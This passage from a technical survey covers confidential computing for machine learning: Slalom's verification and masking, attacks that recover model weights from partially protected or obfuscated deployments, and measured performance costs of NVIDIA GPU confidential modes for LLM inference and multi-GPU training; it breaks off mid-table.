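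A correct *C* always passes. If *C* is wrong, the difference *C* − *AB* has a non-zero entry somewhere, and *C* passes only if the row containing that entry, multiplied by *s*, gives zero. Whatever the other elements of *s* are, at most one value of the element that multiplies this entry produces zero. If the enclave picks each element from a set of |S| values and repeats the check *k* times, then

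probability of missing an error ≤ 1 / |S|ᵏ

Slalom checks each layer twice, using random numbers drawn from about 2²⁰ possible values, so the chance of missing an error in one layer is about 1 in 2⁴⁰. For a 50-layer network, the chance of accepting any wrong result is at most about 1 in 22 billion.

Because the weights stay fixed during inference, the enclave can compute *t* = *Ws* in advance and then only has to compare *x* · *t* with *y* · *s*, where *y* is the unmasked result. In the example, *s* = (3, 8) gives *t* = (14, 49), and both products equal 399, or 11 modulo 97. If the GPU had returned 47 instead of 46, *y* would be (30, 39) and *y* · *s* would be 14 modulo 97, so the check would fail. Because the GPU's operator doesn't know *s*, they cannot choose an error that is sure to pass.

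With checking alone, VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times as fast as it did entirely inside SGX, and with masking added it ran 10.7 times as fast. MobileNet, which does little arithmetic per layer, ran only 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast with checking alone. The figures with masking exclude step 1, in which a trusted party must compute every product *rW*. Slalom therefore suits services with quiet periods for preparing masks, because a constantly busy service would run out of them.

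Slalom does not hide the weights from the server. Tramèr and Boneh also left training as an open problem, because the weights change after every batch and the prepared values of *u* no longer match the new weights.

### Why the published overheads cannot be ranked

These figures come from the survey, which warns readers not to compare them with each other:

| System | What it protects with | Reported result | Compared with |
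|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | TrustZone, for some layers | 3–10% more time | CPU without a TEE |
| PPFL | SGX and TrustZone, for federated learning | About 15% more time | CPU without a TEE |
| Occlumency | SGX, for a whole model | About 72% more time | CPU without a TEE |
| Slalom | SGX with an untrusted GPU | 4–20 times as fast | SGX alone |
| Goten | SGX with an untrusted GPU, for training | 6.84 times as fast | SGX alone |
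| Graviton | A modified GPU | 17–33% more time | Unprotected GPU |

The choice of baseline can make the same system look fast or slow. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds in SGX, 2 seconds on an unprotected GPU, and 10 seconds in a design with partial protection. The design's developers could correctly report either a tenfold speed-up over SGX or a 400% overhead over the GPU.

DarkneTZ's 3% overhead is especially easy to misread because the prototype used no accelerator. A GPU would finish the layers outside TrustZone sooner, so the time spent in TrustZone would be a larger share of the total. The systems also ran different models on different hardware, and some only did inference. The survey repeats GuardNN's ambiguous overhead figure.

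### What attackers recover from the exposed layers

Layer partitioning assumes that the exposed layers reveal little more than the model's answers do. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on five kinds of partial protection. Developers often start from a public model and train it further on private data, and the paper's attack exploits this practice. The attacker takes a similar public model, copies the exposed layers into it, and trains the result on the victim model's answers to a small number of queries.

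For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the stolen copy was 70% accurate when only the last layer was in the TEE, as in DarkneTZ. It was 82% accurate with no protection and 15% accurate when the whole model was in the TEE. Averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset, theft was 3.92 times as successful against DarkneTZ as against a fully protected model, and 4.28 times as successful against an unprotected one.

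DarkneTZ was built mainly to defend against membership inference, so model theft is not the fairest test of it. But Zhang and colleagues' membership attack also succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% without protection. Their attacker makes a complete copy of the model and looks for membership information there. DarkneTZ's original tests found almost no leak because the attacker in those tests did not rebuild the missing layer.

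Moving more layers into the TEE makes the model harder to steal, but it soon removes the advantage of partitioning. When Zhang and colleagues moved layers into the TEE starting from the last, the TEE had to do 82% of the computation on average, and all of it in 8 of the 12 cases, before the model was as hard to steal as a fully protected one. The required share varied so irregularly that a developer would have to run the attacks to find it.

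Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of partitioning a model after training it. Training on private data changes every layer, so any layers the developer then exposes contain private information. Their design, TEESlice, partitions the model before training on private data. It keeps a public model unchanged as a backbone and trains small additional "slices" on the private data. It then removes the least important slices as long as accuracy stays close to the original. The slices run in the TEE, and the GPU computes the backbone's matrix products, which are protected with one-time pads and Freivalds' check, as in Slalom.

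TEESlice ran about 5% of the computation in the TEE. Attempts to steal the model were 1.23 times as successful as against a fully protected model, and membership inference was no better than guessing. On a desktop computer, a version of ResNet18 processed 64 images per second, compared with 8 when run entirely in SGX and 289 without protection. Accuracy usually changed little, although ResNet18 lost about three percentage points on CIFAR-100. The method needs a suitable public model, so it doesn't help a company that has trained all its own weights and wants to keep them secret.

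### Hiding the weights of large language models

Several recent proposals try to put a language model's private weights on an untrusted GPU in disguised form. The TEE alters the weight matrix *W*, the GPU multiplies with the altered matrix, and the TEE corrects the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why this is hard. Adding a fully random matrix *R* would hide *W* well, but the correction would be

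*XW* = *X*(*W* + *R*) − *XR*

and computing *XR* is as much work as computing *XW* in the first place. Slalom avoids this problem because it hides the input, and it can calculate *rW* before the input arrives. *XR* depends on the input, so the TEE cannot prepare it.

Designers therefore choose changes that take little computation to undo, such as shuffling the columns of *W*, rescaling them or adding a mask with a simple structure. These leave traces of the original that an attacker can compare with the public model from which the developer started. *Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., 2025) showed this for five earlier schemes and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, rebuilding classifiers that agreed with the originals on 94–99.5% of test inputs. They also found that ArrowCloak's security argument,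 which relies on a hard problem in cryptography, does not hold.

A month later, Zhou and colleagues showed that ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO, share a weakness. On models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, their extended defence reduced the attack's success to roughly its level against a fully hidden model. But they tested the defence only against an attack designed for the older schemes, and they do not claim that it is secure in general.

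Other systems mask the inputs too, but a language model needs new masks for every token. Some designs save time by making new masks from combinations of a small, fixed set. Saini and colleagues showed that this reuse can expose the protected weights. In their tests, generating fresh masks was 37 to 55 times slower. With fresh masks and a 128-token prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 187 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 3.6 seconds with reused masks. Their enclave software used only one processor thread, so a large CVM would probably be faster.

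The same shortcut weakens the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP, which hide test inputs among the real ones. An attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' check in Slalom does not have this weakness, because the random vector *s* never leaves the TEE.

### Where partial protection still makes sense in 2026

On a server with an H100 or a later NVIDIA GPU that supports confidential computing, there is little reason to split the model, because the GPU's own TEE protects the weights, inputs and results, usually with modest overhead for large models. Zhou and colleagues exclude these GPUs from their study. Liu and colleagues note that mature GPU TEEs are still mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server chips, so partial protection is mainly useful on phones, personal computers and older servers.

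The case for partial protection is strongest when the customer only needs to know that the GPU multiplied correctly, because Freivalds' check has a proven error bound and requires neither masks nor secret weights. Slalom's masking is also sound if the operator already knows the model and only the input is secret, but it suits small models better than language models. In the attention step, a language model multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt, so the TEE has no fixed matrix to use when preparing a mask.

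TEESlice's approach is reasonable for a developer who adds a small private part to a public model. Disguising all the weights of a language model on a user's device is much riskier. It may deter casual copying, but a developer who must keep the weights secret should not put them on the device.

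## What full protection costs on a single GPU

A server whose GPU has its own TEE can protect the whole model. The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly normal speed, so almost all of the slowdown comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a recorded chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300 took only 0.12% longer in confidential mode. Performance on a test of GPU memory access fell 9%, which they do not explain.

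The most detailed breakdown is in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which reports tests of B200 GPUs in a single server. Each comparison used the same GPU, disks and model files, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the use of Intel TDX. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing and benefits if the performance loss looks small. So do Yin and Wang's company, Phala, and Tinfoil, which published *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). All three companies also report large losses with ordinary software, and these results deserve more trust than their best cases.

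With a single GPU, the two encrypted paths that matter are the one that carries data through bounce buffers and the separate channel that carries the commands telling the GPU what to run.

| Stage | What crosses the link | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loading weights | All the weights, once | Encryption on the CPU |
| Prefill (reading the prompt) | The prompt and many commands | Commands, spread over a lot of arithmetic |
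| Decode (producing tokens one step at a time) | Commands and a few new tokens, at every step | Fixed delays at every step |
| Restoring cached data or swapping models | Gigabytes, repeatedly | Encryption on the CPU, and waiting for transfers |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and commands, plus any data that doesn't fit on the GPU | Commands, or encryption if data overflows |

### Loading weights over the encrypted link

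The CPU encrypts everything it sends to the GPU in software. Asad and Grunseid found that large transfers take about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte, which is roughly 10 GB/s. Small transfers are much slower per byte because each has a fixed set-up time of 3 to 6 microseconds. A 4 KB transfer runs at only 0.13 GB/s.

One processor core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s, and only one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding threads doesn't help. With 16 threads, the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang got around this limit by opening several CUDA contexts, or separate workspaces on the GPU. Each context adds transfer capacity, and several processes together reached 34 GB/s.

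Asad and Grunseid give a second speed, 3.5 GB/s, without explaining why it differs from the first. Other measurements vary almost as much. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured 5.8 GB/s on the older H100.

| Transfers from CPU to GPU | GPU | Unprotected, GB/s | Protected, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, large transfers | B200 | Not given | About 10 |
| Asad and Grunseid, second figure | B200 | 51.6 | 3.5 |
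| Yin and Wang, one context | B300 | 55.5 | 11.3 |
| Yin and Wang, several processes | B300 | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Verma and Drean, ordinary memory | B300 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | 55.3 | 5.8 |

Part of the variation may come from pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that a device can fetch data from it directly. Pinned memory is normally faster than ordinary memory, but Verma and Drean found it slower in confidential mode. Transfer size and the number of contexts also affect the speed. Asad and Grunseid don't give enough detail to show which of these factors explains their 3.5 GB/s. Depending on the speed, transferring 60 GB of weights takes between 6 and 17 seconds, compared with about 1 second on an unprotected link.

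Real loading times can be far longer. In Yin and Wang's tests, the default loader of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model. A faster loader took 36 seconds. Spreading the work over eight contexts cut this to 20 seconds, and preparing the contexts in advance cut it to 8.4 seconds.

The reported 34-fold slowdown (287 seconds versus 8.4) compares two runs in confidential mode, so it does not measure how much protection slows loading. Even a single context at 11 GB/s could transfer the whole model in about 6 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must come from how the loader handles the files and divides up the transfers.

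### The cost of each command

Once the weights are on the GPU, little data has to cross the link. But the CPU still has to submit GPU programs, often hundreds for each decode step, and each submission passes through the encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer than before. They conclude that

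extra time per decode step = host submissions per step × about 12 microseconds

They tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, running in vLLM on one B200. The GPU processed a batch of eight requests, so each step produced eight tokens. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second:

- Without protection, a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
- With protection, it took 8 ÷ 1,179 seconds, or 6.79 milliseconds.
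- The difference of 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 185 submissions at just over 12 microseconds each.

Asad and Grunseid say this matches the number of pieces vLLM splits the step into. They do not describe how they counted the pieces, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent count would be.

The extra time per step is roughly fixed, so the percentage increase is smaller when each step does more work. In the example, a step takes 50% longer, so throughput falls by 33%. With the larger batches typical of a busy service, Asad and Grunseid project that the increase in step time would shrink towards 15%.

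Protection slows prefill less because the GPU processes the whole prompt at once. In a test of the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3-Super with 16 simultaneous requests, protection increased the time to the first token by 5%, from 1,058 to 1,114 milliseconds. Longer prompts also reduce the overall loss of throughput. When Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with eight simultaneous requests, protection reduced throughput by 22% with 128-token prompts and answers, but by only 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers.

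### Why CUDA graphs help

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with a single command. To show its effect, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one decode step of a 36-layer model, with about 181 submissions to the GPU.

| How the program ran | Unprotected step | Protected step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation submitted separately | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
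| Whole step in one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both cases. With the graph, the CPU incurs the extra submission overhead once per step instead of 181 times, so nearly all of the slowdown disappears.

The same test shows that 12 microseconds is too low as a general figure. By the formula, 181 submissions should add 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured difference without the graph was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per submission. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured an increase of 18.6 microseconds, from 7.4 to 26, which is closer to 20 than to 12.

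Serving software often can't record the whole step as a single graph. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, which is why so many submissions remain in the example above. With graphs switched off, the same model's throughput fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second. A customer who has to run without graphs, for instance to inspect a model's internal states, can expect to lose about half the throughput at this batch size.

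### Losing the overlap between copying and computing

After each decode step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU, which needs them to manage the requests. Normally, the CPU starts this copy and prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the CPU until the tokens have passed through the bounce buffer and the CPU has decrypted them. The tokens take up very little space, but the CPU cannot submit the next step while it waits, so the GPU runs out of work.

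Asad and Grunseid measured this effect with Qwen3-8B in SGLang, another serving program. Throughput fell by 34% with 16 or 32 simultaneous requests and by 39% with 64. At 64 requests, GPU utilisation dropped from 74% to 57%, and the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. The GPU also drew less power, because it was idle more often.

Nemotron-3-Super was only 1.7–2.8% slower in confidential mode. Its design requires each step to finish before the next can be prepared, so SGLang switches off the overlap between them even without protection, and confidential mode has no overlap to remove.

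The fix is to move the blocking copy to a separate worker thread, which waits for the tokens while the main thread keeps submitting work. In a single-GPU test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. With this and other patches, Qwen2.5-72B was at most 0.6% slower than without protection when handling 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

The "under 1%" in the paper's summary refers to that test, in which every request had 1,024 input and 256 output tokens. Across ten other combinations of lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The patched model was nine times the size of the one that lost 39%, and large models lose less even without the patch. The improvement in time per token is therefore better evidence that the patch works than the drop from 39% to under 1%.

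Yin and Wang tried a simpler remedy, which is to switch off the overlap in vLLM. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests:

| Scheduling | Unprotected, tokens per second | Protected, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| With overlap (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| Without overlap | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Without overlap, protection slows processing by only 1%, but the loss is 9% against the fastest unprotected setting, which is what a customer would normally compare it with. A worker thread did somewhat better at 512 requests, reaching 5,518 tokens per second compared with 6,020 unprotected and 5,026 with the default setting. It therefore closed about half of the gap. Yin and Wang report that it recovered up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the worker thread's speed as a share of the unprotected speed.

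### Commands or copies?

Yin and Wang disagree with the emphasis on submissions. They profiled vLLM and attribute nearly all the lost time to 1,138 small copies from CPU to GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. They infer that every transfer has a fixed set-up time of about 330 microseconds.

That number seems too high, because a single 32-byte copy took only about 40 microseconds in the paper's own tests. Rewriting vLLM to combine these copies or reuse the same memory cut the time per token by at most 1 millisecond, out of about 30. Only the change in scheduling made a large difference. The profile probably recorded all the time the CPU spent waiting inside the copy calls, whatever the cause of the wait.

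Their results also raise a problem for the submission model. With overlap off, protection added only 0.36 milliseconds to a step, although vLLM was still splitting its graphs and making many submissions. One explanation is that the CPU can submit work ahead while the GPU is busy with a large batch, so slow submissions don't delay it. If so, slow submissions would matter mainly for small models and small batches. Asad and Grunseid attribute the 50% increase in their vLLM example to submissions in one passage and to the missing worker thread in another. Both effects are real, but it is uncertain how much each contributed to that increase.

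### Moving cached data and whole models

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache. When GPU memory runs short, the server can move parts of this cache to main memory and restore them later. On a B300, Yin and Wang found that protection raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds when the server had to restore cached data. Switching off the overlap reduced it to 413 milliseconds, so the delay came mainly from transfers interfering with each other rather than from slow encryption.

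Servers can also avoid unnecessary transfers. By default, vLLM moved far more data out of the GPU than it later brought back. Yin and Wang changed it to save only blocks that had appeared at least twice. On an RTX PRO 6000, this cut the outgoing data from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Confidential mode can slow programs far more if they use CUDA's unified memory, which transfers pages on demand. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) points out that these transfers are already slow without encryption. In the worst case reported in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025), a GPU program using unified memory took about 164,000 times as long in confidential mode as it did with that mode off.

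Some services share one GPU among several models and load each when requests for it arrive. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, keeping only one on the GPU at a time. The 20-minute runs used different request patterns and different rules for batching requests.

Protection reduced throughput by 31–41%. When requests had to finish within 40 seconds, 50% met the deadline with protection and 70% without. With an 80-second deadline, more than 90% met it in both modes. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests at the same speed either way, so the whole loss came from loading. A customer could avoid most of this loss by giving each model its own GPU or by swapping models less often.

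### Encrypting data before the GPU asks for it

If a model is too large for the GPU, the server must repeatedly load parts of it onto the GPU. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs about 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Throughput fell by up to 88.2% in confidential mode, because the GPU spent most of its time waiting for the CPU to encrypt the next layers. OPT-30B fits on the GPU, but its cache overflowed when many requests arrived, and serving capacity fell by up to 52.8%.

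PipeLLM encrypts data while the GPU is still busy with earlier work, so it has to predict which data the GPU will need. The order is usually predictable because the software loads layers one after another and restores cached data according to simple rules.

A wrong guess can disrupt more than one transfer, because the GPU accepts only the message with the next counter value. Suppose the next value is 5 and PipeLLM has encrypted layers 8, 9 and 10 with the values 5, 6 and 7. If the GPU needs layer 9 first, PipeLLM can't send it yet, because the next value must be 5. Encrypting layer 9 again with 5 would also leave the messages that follow out of step with the counter.

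PipeLLM can avoid starting over by reordering the requests so that layer 8 goes first, or by sending an empty message that uses up value 5. It needs no changes to the serving software or the hardware, and it reduced the loss to less than 19.6% on models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. It would help less where the order of transfers is hard to predict.

Tan and colleagues also measured fine-tuning on a single GPU with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Protection reduced throughput by 14.0% for OPT-13B and 36.2% for OPT-30B. They chose the largest possible batches to force data out of GPU memory, so the slowdown comes mostly from moving data. Fine-tuning that fits entirely on the GPU should lose less throughput, because each step involves a lot of arithmetic.

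### Ordinary inference on the H100 and H200

Three studies from other groups provide a check on the figures from Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil. For *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B in vLLM on an H100 rented on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 4.4–7.5%, with the smallest losses for large batches and long prompts.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, Mozilla, 2026) reports larger losses on Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B when it was sent 10 requests per second, and by 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 5 requests per second. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected throughput instead of the unprotected throughput.

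The time to the first token rose by 22% and 28%, but these figures are probably a poor measure of how much protection slows prefill. In a separate test, the same GPU completed at most about 1.5 Mistral requests per second. If requests were of similar length in both tests, 10 per second would have overloaded the GPU, and requests would have spent most of the delay in a queue. Protection also lowers the load a server can handle. In the separate test, throughput for Qwen3-30B-A3B levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with protection and 1.01 without.

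Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. Two of them belong to Scontain, which makes the confidential computing software that their system, *ENCLAVEX*, builds on, so this study also has a commercial interest behind it. *ENCLAVEX* reports an overhead of 35.0–62.8% in tokens per second, smallest for the largest batches. These percentages, too, seem to be relative to the protected speed, since they roughly fit the reported 35.2–73.9% increase in the time between tokens only on that reading. If so, protection reduced throughput by 26–39%.

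That is still several times what Chrapek and colleagues found with a similar model. Schambach and colleagues used a more compact number format and a newer GPU, so each step was probably shorter and the fixed delays made up a larger share of it. They also used a TensorRT-LLM version from early 2025. Verma and Drean tested a 2026 version that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode, and found a slowdown of only about 1% in some cases.

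### When a protected CPU is cheaper

A customer with a small model can also run it without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel server processors, using their built-in matrix units. On a single processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5–10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. With two processors the loss rose to 12–24%, partly because the link between them is encrypted and partly because TDX places data in the wrong processor's memory.

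They then compared the price of a million tokens from Llama 2 7B, using Google Cloud's spot prices for the CPUs. For small batches and short prompts, the protected H100 was up to 100% more expensive than the CPU, because most of the GPU's capacity went unused. The prices became equal at a batch size of 128. With longer prompts, the GPU became cheaper at smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% price advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

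Intel supported the study and supplied hardware. Spot prices change often, and the result applies to small models with little traffic. A 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two processors it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read.

### Why the published figures differ so much

The next table expresses the main results in the same way, as the share of unprotected throughput that a customer loses.

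| Study | GPU and software | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | About 0–6.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, vLLM | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Verma and Drean | B300, vLLM | Gemma 4 31B, eight requests | 11–22% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Four models under full load | 13–28% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15–17% |
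| Schambach and colleagues | H200, TensorRT-LLM of 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 26–39% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Swapping three models | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, unpatched SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, vLLM without CUDA graphs | Qwen3.5-9B | 48% |
| Tan and colleagues | H100, without PipeLLM | Model larger than GPU memory | Up to 88% |

Software explains much of the range. The best and worst inference results on the B200 come from the same server, with different models and settings. The relative loss also depends on the amount of work per step, and it is larger on a faster GPU because the arithmetic takes less time but the delays stay the same. With similar Qwen models and vLLM's default settings, Yin and Wang measured losses of 11% on an H200 and 21% on a B300. This helps explain why Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024)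 reported a loss of less than 5% for typical queries, while the company found much larger losses on newer hardware.

Some techniques that normally save time also add traffic. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

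A test can also understate the overhead by leaving the GPU underused. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% when they sent GPT-OSS-120B a fixed 1.19 requests per second. The GPU had enough idle time to absorb the delays without falling behind. The result is correct for a lightly loaded service but doesn't show how many more GPUs a busy one would need.

### Does NVIDIA's 98% hold up?

Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0–7.5% when NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs. The tests used a patched version of SGLang, two combinations of prompt and answer length, and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Average throughput was about 96% of normal. In July 2026, NVIDIA advertised "up to 98%" of normal performance, a level that only two of the 14 results reached.

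"Up to 98%" is therefore accurate as a best case, but the headline omits "up to" and presents 98% as the general result. NVIDIA measured the time to the first token but did not publish it, so the claim covers only steady token production. The tests did not cover unpatched software, restored caches or swapped models.

They don't directly show the cost on one GPU either, because a model of that size needs several. The closest single-GPU evidence is Asad and Grunseid's test of patched SGLang, where the median loss across ten combinations of lengths was 1.2%. With a large model that stays on the GPU, full CUDA graphs and a worker thread for the copies, 98% of unprotected performance is realistic. For a busy service with default settings on a Blackwell GPU, 65–90% is a reasonable planning range.

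## Linking many accelerators in one protected system

The largest language models do not fit on one GPU, so several GPUs share the model and exchange intermediate results. A TEE on each chip does not protect the cables and switches between the chips. In the H100 server that Gu and colleagues examined, every GPU connects to four NVSwitch chips, which pass NVLink traffic between GPUs. An attacker at a switch or on a link could read or alter that traffic. Each GPU therefore blocks both the host and other GPUs from accessing its protected memory.

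Each GPU must also verify that it is exchanging data with a genuine GPU in the right mode. Lee and colleagues assume that each pair of GPUs establishes a shared key before exchanging data. If every GPU communicates with every other, *n* GPUs need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is 28 for a server with eight GPUs and 2,556 for a rack with 72.

How much data crosses the links depends on how the developer divides the work:

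- With data parallelism, each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different examples. In training, the GPUs combine their gradients at every step.
- With tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer. The GPUs have to add up their partial results at every layer, in an operation called an all-reduce.
- With expert parallelism, the GPUs divide up the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, which are groups of weights that each process only some of the tokens. Tokens travel to the GPU that holds their expert and back, in an operation called an all-to-all.
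- With pipeline parallelism, each GPU computes a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU.

### Hopper: slow and protected, or fast and exposed

Hopper's first confidential mode avoided the problem by not using NVLink, which left no NVLink traffic to tap. In this mode, each CVM can have only one GPU, and GPUs cannot exchange data directly (NVIDIA, 2025, release notes for driver version 580). A server can host several such CVMs, but a program that spans them has to send its data through the CPUs, which is slow, and the customer has to encrypt the traffic between CVMs.

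Encrypting NVLink traffic on Hopper was possible in principle. NVIDIA explains in its introduction to Protected PCIe that a copy engine would have to encrypt the data before it left one GPU, and another would have to decrypt it on arrival, which adds delay and restricts how programs can move data. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, so Protected PCIe trusts NVLink instead. This mode, generally available since driver version 570, assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches of a server to one CVM. Data is still encrypted over PCIe but crosses NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

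Host software still can't reach the data, but someone with physical access to the server might. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this and lists some practical obstacles. Equipment for decoding NVLink is probably hard to get because the technology is proprietary, and the attacker would have to modify the circuit board, which could disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These obstacles make an attack harder, but none is a cryptographic guarantee. A customer whose threat model includes a determined data-centre operator should not rely on them, especially to protect model weights, which stay valuable for a long time.

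Protected PCIe has other restrictions. It works only on air-cooled HGX servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches, and it supports only one library for exchanges between GPUs, NVIDIA's own NCCL. It can't replace its encryption keys while running, so the customer has to restart the CVM to get new ones. If the supply of initialisation vectors for a key runs out, the application crashes.

### What encrypting every message cost in 2025

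NVIDIA might have wanted to avoid encryption between Hopper GPUs because it can greatly slow training. In January 2025, Lee and colleagues reported on data-parallel training with every message between GPUs encrypted and authenticated, which neither of Hopper's two supported modes offers. On four GPUs, a training step took on average 8.68 times as long as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL.

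The GPUs combined their gradients with a ring all-reduce. Suppose three GPUs have each divided their gradients into chunks *a*, *b* and *c*. In the first step, GPU 0 sends its *a* to GPU 1, GPU 1 sends its *b* to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends its *c* to GPU 0. Each GPU adds the chunk it receives to its own matching chunk. In the second step, it passes that sum to the next GPU, which adds its own chunk. Every GPU then has the complete sum of one chunk, and two more steps distribute these sums to all three GPUs.

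With *n* GPUs, the operation takes 2(*n* − 1) steps. In each one, every GPU has to encrypt one chunk and decrypt another, because it can't add up numbers that are still encrypted. The amount of data hardly grows with the number of GPUs, since each chunk is only 1/*n* of the gradients:

data sent per GPU = 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × size of the gradients

With four GPUs, this is 1.5 times the size of the gradients, and with eight it is 1.75 times. The number of messages grows much faster, from 6 to 14, and encrypting and authenticating each one adds a fixed overhead.

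PyTorch, the training software, made this worse because it normally starts an all-reduce as soon as some of the gradients are ready, so that communication overlaps with the remaining calculations. Training a large model therefore involves many small all-reduces per step. Lee and colleagues configured PyTorch to collect more gradients before each exchange, which cut the slowdown to 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four. They report the 3.03 figure for GPT-2-XL in the abstract but for four GPUs in general in the introduction, so it is unclear how far the other models improved. Larger messages removed much of the overhead without new hardware, but not enough to make encrypted training attractive.

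### Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware

Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink, so data no longer has to pass through a copy engine to be encrypted. Software support came later than the chips. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 described CVMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but according to the release notes from the same month, the software allowed only one. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user found that NVLink did not appear in a CVM with eight GPUs. A user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

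NVIDIA has since added the feature to its supported software. The *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture list multi-GPU support for the B200 in version 1.0.0 and for the B300 in version 1.1.0. All GPUs on the host must be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU CVM must receive all of them, so a cloud provider can't split an eight-GPU server between two customers with four GPUs each. The RTX PRO 6000 is still limited to one GPU per CVM. According to the driver 580 notes, that GPU encrypts its traffic to external memory, which answers the question about its exposed memory chips.

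| Mode | GPUs per CVM | Traffic between GPUs | What an attacker on the GPU links can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Goes through the CPUs | Nothing, because the links are unused |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext on NVLink | The data itself |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted on NVLink | Probably the timing and amount of traffic |

In mixture-of-experts models, traffic patterns may reveal which experts the tokens need, because the amount of data sent to each GPU depends on that choice. NVIDIA does not say in its public documents whether NVLink encryption hides these patterns.

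A forum reply promises encryption at "(near) line speeds". Asad and Grunseid measured the difference on four B200s:

| Test | Unprotected | Encrypted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
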